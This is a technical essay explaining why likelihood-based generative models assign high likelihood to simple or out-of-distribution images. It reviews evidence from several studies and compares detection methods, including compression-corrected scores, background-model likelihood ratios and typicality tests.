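There is a sound argument for whole data sets, and it needs neither a compressor nor a measure of complexity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply the cross-entropy identity to foreign data R instead of P:

Σ R(x) log₂(1/Q(x)) = H(R) + D(R‖Q).

Training reduces D(P‖Q), but the average code length of R also depends on R's own entropy. Here is an example with made-up numbers for 32 × 32 colour images:

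| Data | Entropy, bits per image | Divergence from Q | Average code length | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, P | 9,000 | 600 | 9,600 | 3.13 |
| Foreign data, R | 4,500 | 2,500 | 7,000 | 2.28 |

The model fits R much worse than it fits P, with a divergence more than four times as large. Images from R still take 2,600 fewer bits on average because they vary less. R's divergence would have to exceed 5,100 bits before its images took more bits on average than those from P.

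This can happen even with a perfect model. Let P be 100 flips of the 0.9 coin, let Q equal P, and let R always produce 100 heads. R has zero entropy and a divergence of 15.2 bits, so its code is much shorter than the 46.9-bit average for P. If R instead always produces 100 tails, its entropy is still zero, but its divergence is 332 bits. Low entropy therefore makes a short average code possible, but the code is short only if the divergence is also low.

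Entropy also differs from visual complexity, since a data set that repeats one picture of static has zero entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suppose that CIFAR-10 has more entropy than SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, because CIFAR-10's images are more complex. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that entropy is hard to estimate for such high-dimensional data.

We can get an upper bound on H(R) from a second model trained on R. If that model needs 5,000 bits on average for new images from R, then H(R) is at most about 5,000 bits, so D(R‖Q) in the example above is at least about 2,000 bits. We have no comparable way to get a lower bound on H(P), so we can't tell from the measured code lengths how much of the difference is due to entropy and how much to the model's fit.

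### Adding noise to the foreign data

An experiment can raise the entropy of R deliberately. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on photographs of faces. Both models gave unaltered house numbers higher likelihoods than images of the kind they were trained on. Kim and Yoon then added Gaussian noise to the house numbers. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, the order of the likelihoods reversed almost completely.

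They also prove a bound that helps to explain the reversal. If R has entropy H(R) and d dimensions, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ raises the entropy to at least

(d/2) × log₂(2^(2H(R)/d) + 2πeσ²) bits,

with σ measured in grey levels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is 2.56 grey levels. For the R in the table, the bound then gives about 10,600 bits. That already exceeds the 9,600 bits for P, and the divergence can only add to it. So no model with that average on P could give the noisy images a shorter average code.

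Lu and colleagues saw the same reversal with weaker noise. They give the noise's variance as 0.0064, but the change they report in pixel variance matches a standard deviation of 0.0064. At that noise level, the bound in the example is about 8,800 bits, so to cause the reversal the noise would also have to make the images fit the model worse.

### When the average carries over to single draws

A shorter average code for R doesn't mean that most images from R have shorter codes than most images from P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to say when it does. If R's average is shorter by μ bits, and the difference in code length between an image drawn from R and one drawn from P has variance v, then the image from R has the shorter code with probability at least 1 − v/μ².

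In the example, μ is 2,600. If the code lengths have standard deviations of 1,500 bits for P and 800 bits for R, v is 1,700² and the guarantee is 57%. If both standard deviations were a third as large, the guarantee would be 95%. The true probability may be much higher than the guarantee. In the first case, it is about 94% if the code lengths follow a bell curve. But the variance matters because photographs differ a lot in how predictable they are.

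The decomposition also doesn't explain how models behave when the two data sets have no images in common. A perfect model of P would give every image from R a probability of zero, so their average code length would be infinite. Actual models give these images finite and often short codes. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

### Single images

None of this explains why Q gives one particular image a short code. An image has no entropy of its own, and it could belong to many different data sets. If we let R be the distribution that always produces x, then H(R) is zero and D(R‖Q) is −log₂ Q(x). The identity becomes

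−log₂ Q(x) = 0 + (−log₂ Q(x)),

which is true of every image, simple or complex. Nor does the decomposition explain why a model ranks the simple photographs within CIFAR-10 above the complex ones, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

It does help with a related puzzle, which is why models hardly ever generate the foreign images that they rate so highly. Suppose that R in the table chooses evenly among 2^4,500 images and that Q gives each of them a 7,000-bit code. The probability that Q generates any of them is

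2^4,500 × 2^(−7,000) = 2^(−2,500).

Nobody will ever see that happen because there are too few of these images, even though each is 2^2,600 times as probable as a training image with a code of average length. Simple images are always scarce, so a model can assign them short codes using a negligible part of its total probability. Making those codes longer would free almost no probability for the training data.

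Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about densities in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, using a model of points in three dimensions that mixes two bell-shaped clusters. The main cluster has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation ε in the third. The foreign cluster has standard deviation σ in only one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds a tiny share δ of the probability. The density at the centre of the foreign cluster is higher than at the centre of the main one whenever ε is less than about σ × δ.

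For instance, let σ be 1, ε one ten-millionth and δ one millionth. The foreign centre then has ten times the density of the main one, but only one sample in a million comes from the foreign cluster. Which centre has the shorter code depends on the bin width. With bins a billionth of a unit wide, the foreign centre takes 67 bits and the main centre 70. With bins a thousandth of a unit wide, the foreign centre takes 31 bits and the main centre 23. These coarser bins contain the full thickness of both clusters, so the foreign cluster's thinness in an extra direction no longer shortens its code.

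Precision can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values and also favours simple foreign images. The coding budget doesn't explain it either, since it equally allows long codes for simple images. Kamkari and colleagues look for the reason in the networks. They cite earlier evidence that flows concentrate on local features and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which raises the likelihood of any image with the same local patterns, and they suspect that other types of model behave the same way.

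## Measuring whether image models give simple images higher likelihood

Anyone with an image model and a file compressor can test whether the model gives simple images higher likelihood. Researchers have run this test since 2018, and most of the models they tested do favor simple images. The measured strength of the link between simplicity and likelihood depends a good deal on which images they included.

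### How to run the test

1. Put every image in the same format, such as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Resizing smooths an image, so the compressor should get the same resized version that the model scores.
2. Compute each image's negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, at the same precision throughout.
3. Compress each image losslessly and divide the compressed length by the number of values. Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and a newer format called FLIF, and left out the file headers.
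4. Correlate the two numbers across the images.

The *Spearman correlation* compares ranks. If there are n images without ties, and d is the difference between an image's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

If five images rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by code length and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by file size, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. The *Pearson correlation* uses the values themselves instead of their ranks, so a few extreme images can dominate it. The sign of either correlation depends on whether images are scored by complexity or simplicity. A correlation of −0.9 between file size and likelihood and one of +0.9 between simplicity and likelihood both mean that simpler images tend to get higher likelihood.

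Simple images also tend to have low contrast and plain backgrounds, so a correlation between simplicity and likelihood can't separate the effects of these properties. To separate them, the researcher has to edit the images so that only their complexity changes, which is difficult.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

The best-known result comes from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, in which Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on one set of images and computed the likelihoods it assigned to another.

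| Glow trained on | Scored on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 3,300 fewer bits for an average house-number image than for an average CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. The gap was present throughout training and hardly changed when the researchers averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained models. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood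 than house numbers.

The third row shows that a Glow trained on SVHN needs only 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN images. The model trained on CIFAR-10 therefore uses at least about 0.33 bits per dimension more than necessary, or about 1,000 bits per image. Despite this poor fit, it still gives SVHN images shorter codes than CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation based on variance. The pixel values of SVHN's house-number images have a similar average to those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. If the log-density curves downwards around the shared average, data that stay closer to that average have a higher average log-density. For a standard normal density, reducing the variance of the data from 1 to 0.8 raises the average log-density by about 0.14 bits per dimension. They derived a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow, and it predicted a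 higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. They also moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood as predicted.

Two data sets differ in many ways, however, and variance is only one of them.

### Twelve data sets and a file compressor

In 2019, Serrà and colleagues widened the comparison to twelve data sets, from single-colour images to pure noise. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78.

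These figures pool all twelve data sets. The next table shows results for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. Its last two columns compare a random image from the row with a random CIFAR-10 training image. One gives the chance that the row's image has a smaller PNG size, and the other gives the chance that it has a shorter code length.

| Images | Average code length per value | Larger PNG | Longer code under the model |
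|---|---|---|---|
| A single random colour | 0.25 | 0% | 0.6% |
| MNIST digits | 0.55 | 0% | 0.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 1.19 | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Celebrity faces | 2.42 | 41.4% | 62.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2.51 | 35.7% | 59.9% |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 2.51 | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 100% | 100% |

CIFAR-10's own test images average 2.21. (The paper labels these averages as bits per dimension, but 2.21 would be a surprisingly good result for this model, so they may be in nats. The ranking is the same either way.)

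PNG size and code length agree almost perfectly at the extremes, but not in the middle. Traffic signs usually make smaller PNG files than CIFAR-10 photographs yet usually get longer codes, and so do faces. This would make sense if the model has learned something about CIFAR-10 that doesn't carry over to faces and signs. The correlation of −0.96 across all twelve sets therefore overstates how well file size predicts likelihood among ordinary photographs, since much of it comes from plain colours and noise.

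The digits also have an unfair advantage because they are grey images, copied into all three colour channels to fit the format. Once a model of colour images has encoded the first copy, it can encode the other two with almost no extra bits.

### Changing the complexity deliberately

To vary complexity alone, Serrà and colleagues took images of random noise, averaged the pixels within square blocks, and enlarged the result to the original size. Blocks one pixel wide leave the noise unchanged, and blocks 32 pixels wide produce a single colour. The likelihood under Glow rose steadily with block size.

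They attributed the rise in likelihood to lower complexity, because only the block size differed. But averaging also reduces contrast. The original noise has a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels. Averaging over blocks four pixels wide cuts this to about 18, and with blocks 32 pixels wide nearly every image is close to mid-grey. The variance explanation therefore predicts the same rise in likelihood.

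Their data contain a cleaner comparison, between the single-colour images and the noise images. They drew each single colour at random from the full range, so individual pixel values have exactly the same distribution in both sets. Only the relation between neighbouring pixels differs, and the average code length is 8.22 for the noise and 0.25 for the single colours. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, both sets have a variance of about 0.083, compared with 0.063 for CIFAR-10. The single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all, although a ranking by variance would have placed them below the photographs.

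Osada and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real photographs. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels and more complex by adding noise, then scored these images and a set of averaged noise images under five normalizing flows. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, the flow mapped simpler images closer to the centre of the latent space, which raises their likelihood because the density is highest there. Three of the flows can stretch space by different amounts for different images, and all three stretched it more for simpler ones, which also raises the likelihood.

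They attribute this to the concentration of density at the centre of the latent space, which they argue attracts simple images. Their explanation relies on a coincidence in the case of house numbers. It holds that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 should place these images far from the centre because they are unfamiliar, but that their simplicity brings them back to a distance of about 55, the same as for CIFAR-10 images. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe where the flow would have placed the house numbers without the effect of simplicity.

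Diffusion models also give simple images higher density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images that these models give the highest density. A diffusion model normally adds a little noise at each step as it generates an image. They ran this process down to a chosen noise level, then finished it without adding noise, which steers the image towards regions of higher density. When they switched early, while the image was still very noisy, the results were blank. Switching later gave cartoon-like drawings, and switching near the end gave blurry pictures. All of these had higher density than ordinary samples, even the cartoons, although the training sets contained none.

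Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and that stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the correlation between likelihood and PNG size had a magnitude of 0.97. But the set contained 192 images at each of seven levels of blur, from none to extreme, so the correlation mostly reflects the effect of blurring and could be much lower among unedited faces.

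*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed that the pattern persists in rectified flows, a newer type of model related to diffusion.

### Six networks, nearly one ranking

In April 2026, Lu and colleagues ranked the images within a single test set, CIFAR-10, which avoids pooling very different data sets. They compared six networks. They added up the log-probabilities of the pixels or tokens for the autoregressive models PixelCNN++ and iGPT, and used the usual density calculations for Glow and a diffusion model.

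The other two, I-JEPA and DINOv2, turn an image into a list of features and don't define a likelihood. For these models, Lu and colleagues used a score modelled on the change-of-variables formula. It combines a Gaussian density for the features with the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, which measures how strongly the network stretches space around the image. The score isn't guaranteed to come from a density that integrates to 1, so it doesn't give a code length.

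They measured simplicity in two ways, by JPEG file size and by the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. JPEG file size ranks images by how much detail they contain, though it isn't a lossless code length either, because JPEG discards some detail. In the table, positive Spearman correlations mean simpler images score higher.

| Network | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with small brightness differences |
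|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The results depend a lot on how complexity is measured. Of the four models, PixelCNN++ has the strongest link between simplicity and likelihood by JPEG size, but the third strongest by brightness differences.

The networks also rank images similarly. Although the diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, its ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s. Both rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with iGPT's.

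DINOv2 is the exception, as its ranking of CIFAR-10 images was unrelated to those of PixelCNN++, iGPT and the diffusion model, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because they enlarged these tiny images to DINOv2's input size. That can't be the whole reason, since they enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model too. On larger ImageNet photographs of eagles, DINOv2 was no longer an exception, and the rankings of the three networks had correlations of 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG simplicity.

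The retraining experiments in the previous section count against the obvious explanation that the training data contain many simple images. Glow and iGPT kept much the same ranking even after training on a single complex photograph, and only PixelCNN++ lost it. All three had originally given that photograph the lowest density of any training image.

Glow's ranking before training already resembled its final ranking, and was even closer to its rankings after training on a single photograph, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.75. So much of the ranking Glow appears to learn from one photograph existed before training, while iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquired their rankings in training.

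### Why the cause must lie partly in the model

Shannon's theorem describes the best code for P, and that code has no codeword for an image that P never produces. CIFAR-10 has no images of white digits on black, yet the code lengths PixelCNN++ assigns to such images are about a quarter of those it assigns to CIFAR-10 test photographs.

When nobody knows exactly what P contains, a nearly blank picture might be a rare photograph, and the theorem might account for its high likelihood. The single-image experiment removes this uncertainty because P is one busy photograph. iGPT and Glow still ranked unseen simple images highest. The theorem can't explain that ranking, so at least part of the cause must be the network and the way it learns.

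Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that the training objective does not prevent a model from giving foreign images high likelihood. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of foreign images, there is another density with exactly the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the foreign ones. The construction keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training images, which together hold at most half of the probability, and concentrates the rest around the foreign images. Both densities have the same training loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one a model learns.

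Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to give high likelihood to CIFAR-10 and low likelihood to images of house numbers, and the flows learned to do so. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why flows give simpler images higher likelihood.

| Proposed cause | Results that count against it |
|---|---|
| The training set contains many simple images | iGPT and Glow rank simple images highest after training on one complex photograph |
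| Foreign images have less pixel variance | Plain random colours have more variance than CIFAR-10 and a higher likelihood; faint noise reverses the SVHN result |
| Flows stretch space more around simple images | The effect persists in flows with constant stretching, and in PixelCNN++ |
| Simple images collect at the centre of the latent space | The latent term accounts for little of Glow's ranking |
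| Foreign data have less entropy | The same ranking appears within one data set |
| Networks rely on local pixel patterns | PixelCNN++, a very local model, loses its ranking after training on one image |

The noise experiment in the second row raises SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which closes about 0.3% of the gap to CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the order of the likelihoods reverses. Lu and colleagues conclude that an approximation around the average image is far too coarse to explain real densities.

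The result rules out explaining the reversal by comparing overall variances, but a variance explanation that includes the relations between pixels could still be consistent with it. Suppose a model predicts that neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.005 on the same scale. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 to each pixel hardly changes the variance of either one, but it more than quadruples the average squared difference between them. If the model uses a normal distribution for that difference, encoding it takes about 2.4 extra bits per pair.

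### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

I think the most plausible shared cause, as that example suggests, is that each pixel in a simple image is easy to predict from the pixels around it.

 

Kirichenko and colleagues show how this works in flows like Glow. Each layer leaves some values unchanged and uses them to predict the others. It then subtracts the prediction and multiplies the error by a factor that can differ from pixel to pixel. The logarithms of these factors add up to the layer's Jacobian term, so larger factors raise the likelihood, but only if the errors are small enough to stay near the centre of the latent space after multiplication.

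If the typical error is 0.1, the layer can multiply it by about 10, which contributes 3.32 bits per value. In a smooth area where the error is 0.01, the layer can multiply it by 100, which contributes 6.64 bits. The multiplied error is about 1 in both cases, so the latent term is the same and the smooth area's advantage comes entirely from the Jacobian term. This fits what Lu and colleagues measured in Glow, where the ranking by likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the Jacobian term but only 0.588 with the ranking by latent density.

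The restricted Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues built stretches every image by the same factor. With a fixed factor of 10, the smooth area's error becomes 0.1 instead of 1. This is closer to the centre, so the latent term shortens the code by about 0.7 bits. The pull towards the centre that Osada and colleagues observed could therefore be another result of easy prediction. PixelCNN++ has no varying Jacobian term, but it can concentrate its probability on a few values when a pixel is predictable from its neighbours.

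Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, tested how far local patterns alone can reproduce Glow's ranking of images by likelihood. They scored each pixel by its difference from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Summed over each image, these scores had Spearman correlations above 0.83 with the likelihoods from full Glow models. For small Glow models trained on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlations were above 0.95. The likelihoods from full models trained separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two other photograph collections had correlations above 0.96 with one another.

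They also split images into waves of different frequencies and combined the strengths of the waves in one image with the positions of the waves in another. The result looks like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths and less than 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the positions.

Changing the architecture weakens the effect. Glow normally uses convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with layers that connect all pixels, a model trained on clothing gave the clothing a higher likelihood than handwritten digits in 81% of pairs, up from 15%. But the new model compressed much worse, needing 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. Kirichenko and colleagues made it harder for their flows to copy information from nearby pixels, which corrected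 the order for clothing and digits. In a model of faces with restricted prediction networks, however, house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Convolutions can't be the only reason these models give simple images higher likelihood, since iGPT processes an image as a sequence and has no built-in bias toward neighbouring pixels. It may learn from its training data that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which is true even in a busy photograph. That would explain why training on one image is enough. It wouldn't explain the PixelCNN++ result, unless that model overfitted its only training image, as Lu and colleagues suspect.

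### Repetitive text

Language models also give very high probabilities to some clearly atypical strings. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a test that feeds a model the same short sentence about a cemetery again and again. The probability of each next token rises quickly and then levels off close to 1. If a ten-token sentence takes 30 bits the first time and each of its tokens later reaches a probability of 0.99, each further copy takes about 0.15 bits.

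*DharmaOCR* (2026) credits Holtzman and colleagues with showing that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) likewise found surprisingly low perplexity in text that had collapsed into repetition.

Much of this is sensible prediction. Any code that learns as it goes, including Laplace's rule for coin flips, needs fewer bits for a pattern it has already seen many times. But a program that generates text by always choosing very probable tokens can get stuck repeating itself, the equivalent of 100 heads from the 0.9 coin. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning.

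Loops also appear without a prompt. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of outputs contained repetitive or otherwise degenerate text. The share was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's.

As with images, researchers disagree about how much of the repetition in generated text comes from the data and how much from the network. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared models of similar size, all trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Starting from two random tokens, each model repeatedly added its most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia, with 160 million parameters, ended up repeating a single token in 43% of 96 trials. GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, did so in 5%, and RWKV and Mamba models of comparable size never did.

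The training text therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself, although the models also differed in their training schedules and other details. The test provides little evidence about ordinary writing, because the effect vanished in four of six models when they were given 16 tokens. Vera Zúñiga also acknowledges stronger evidence for the influence of data. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were and found that more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output.

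## Using code length to detect unusual inputs

A classifier trained on skin lesions will return a diagnosis even for a photograph of a carpet, so its operator needs a way to catch out-of-distribution inputs first. Researchers most often use the link between likelihood and code length to detect such inputs. But a short code is weak evidence that an image resembles the training data if the model gives simple images short codes whatever it was trained on.

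### A threshold on likelihood

The simplest test, which goes back to a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop, flags an image if its code is too long:

−log₂ Q(x) > t.

The operator can set t using ordinary images, for example so that the test wrongly flags 5% of them. The test assumes that foreign images get longer codes than ordinary ones.

A lower t catches more foreign images but also wrongly flags more ordinary ones. The *ROC curve* plots the share of foreign images caught against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged, for every value of t. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

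When Serrà and colleagues ran this test with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for SVHN's house numbers was 0.083, far worse than guessing. Reversing the test would raise the AUC to 0.917, but the reversed test would miss random noise, which the original detects perfectly.

The threshold works well in the other direction. With a flow trained on house numbers, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.987 for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. The failure also seems to be uncommon in tables of measurements, the subject of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

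### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for complexity with the score

S(x) = −log₂ Q(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size after lossless compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score is suspicious. Since a compressor is in effect a second model, S compares two codes for the same image, one specialised in the training data and one general. In other words, it is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

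Glow's average code lengths are 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN. Suppose a compressor needs 4.5 and 2.7. Subtracting the compressor's lengths from Glow's gives scores of −1.04 and −0.31, so SVHN looks more suspicious despite its shorter codes.

One suggested rule flags every image with S above zero, but a threshold based on the scores of ordinary images is safer. If Q were equal to P, the suggested rule would cause almost no false alarms, since a code fixed in advance is rarely many bits shorter than the ideal code. But it would miss the house numbers in this example, because the compressor is so inefficient that even a badly fitting model gives them shorter codes.

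The argument that likelihood tracks simplicity relied on a nearly constant gap between model code length and compressed size, but the detector works only if that gap differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Images tested | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
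| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images (not foreign) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction helps most with images that look very different from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 contains similar small photographs but has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten, and PixelCNN++ does little better than guessing on it. Glow's 0.736 probably overstates its performance, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the ordinary ones, and the last row shows that Glow's score also rates new images from CIFAR-10 itself as somewhat unusual.

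Osada and colleagues found worse failures when they repeated the test with JPEG2000. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.941 on SVHN but only 0.360 on TinyImageNet. For a flow trained on SVHN, it was 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Kamkari and colleagues got 0.771 for that last pair, still well below the 0.987 from plain likelihood. Photographs get long codes from a model trained on SVHN's house numbers partly because they are complex, and subtracting the compressed size removes that useful evidence. The gap between 0.081 and 0.771 suggests that implementation details matter a lot, as they easily can when a score is a small difference between two large numbers.

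In 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that a JPEG-based version of the correction doesn't remove the ranking of images from simple to complex. Within CIFAR-10, the corrected Glow ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. This doesn't contradict the good results on SVHN, because a test can separate two data sets and still rank the images within each one by simplicity.

The figure of 0.96 is odd, though, because it is higher than for any of the uncorrected networks in the same comparison, and a correction for complexity should lower it. Lu and colleagues define "JPEG complexity" as the *negative* of the file size and label the corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". Read literally, adding the two would strengthen the preference for simple images instead of offsetting it. The sign needs checking before anyone relies on the result.

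### Comparing with a background model

Instead of a file compressor, the second code can come from a second trained model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the score

log₂ Q(x) − log₂ Q₀(x),

where Q₀ is a *background model* and a low score is suspicious. They train Q₀ on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some of the values at random, typically 10% to 20%. This damages the shapes of objects but preserves broad statistics, such as how much of an image is black.

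The method assumes that an input consists of a background and a foreground that are independent, and that both models encode the background equally well, so the background terms cancel. In pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with log-likelihood, so the background had a large effect. For a PixelCNN++ trained on clothing, the AUC for detecting digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. For one trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting SVHN images rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

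Ren and colleagues developed the method for DNA. They trained a model on sequences of 250 letters from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new. The ratio raised the AUC from 0.626 to 0.755. The gain is smaller than for images, but the task is closer to a real application because the foreign sequences come from relatives of the known bacteria.

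The amount of damage needs tuning. Ren and colleagues tuned it on other foreign data, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images for the test on SVHN, though they found that simulated foreign data can also work. The method has not worked as well with flows. For flows trained on CIFAR-10, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.299 on SVHN, and Osada and colleagues measured 0.542.

Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed a version that uses a background model trained on a broad collection of images, and it did better. Osada and colleagues measured 0.751 for it on SVHN and above 0.6 on every data set they tried.

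All these ratios involve a guess about R. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the ratio of R's probability to P's detects the largest possible share of inputs from R at any given rate of false alarms. A file compressor is a reasonable stand-in for R if the foreign images are smooth or repetitive, but a poor one if they are ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### Testing for typical code lengths

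A third approach also flags codes that are too short. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a sample almost never comes from the point of highest density. One hundred heads from the 0.9 coin was one example, and a bell curve in many dimensions is another.

In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, each squared coordinate averages 1. The squared distance from the origin therefore averages 3,072, and samples lie near a radius of √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The radius has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so about 95% of samples lie between 54 and 57. The density at the origin is about 2^2,216 times the density at radius 55.4, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples almost never land there.

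Their test takes a batch of M inputs and flags it if

| (1/M) × Σ −log₂ Q(x) − H | > ε,

where H is the model's entropy. They estimate H by the average code length of the training data, which worked better than using samples from the model. To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of M images from ordinary data held out of training and choose a value that 99% of these batches stay below.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive. If code lengths vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, a difference of 0.2 in the average is too small to detect from one image. The average over 100 images has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the same difference is four standard deviations. This helps someone checking a batch of data from a new camera, but not someone who has to accept or reject single images.

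The test detected several of the foreign data sets that a plain threshold fails to detect. However, Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that results for the same pair of data sets varied drastically with the type of model.

With a flow, one can instead measure the distance from an image's latent vector z to the shell, | ‖z‖ − √d |. This test fails on the best-known case, because the latent vectors of house numbers (SVHN) lie on the same shell as those of CIFAR-10 photographs. Osada and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.479 on SVHN, compared with 0.895 on faces. The latent distance leaves out the Jacobian term, which probably accounts for much of the house numbers' higher likelihood.

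In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. Replacing one string with ten tails in the 0.9 coin's typical set with the string of 100 heads keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. Under the new set, 100 heads counts as normal and the removed string counts as unusual.

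They also prove that every test based on a score for single inputs fails to detect some foreign sources, even if P is known exactly. Suppose a foreign source flips the 0.9 coin 100 times and then moves all the tails to the end. The number of tails is unchanged, so the code lengths under P have the same distribution, and neither a threshold nor a typicality test can do better than guessing. Subtracting the compressed size would expose this source, since sorted strings compress well, but the corrected score would miss other sources.

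*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes the related criticism that all these methods reduce the model's response to one or a few numbers. It proposes comparing batches by the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that computes probabilities through a network of sums and products.

### Keeping two measurements apart

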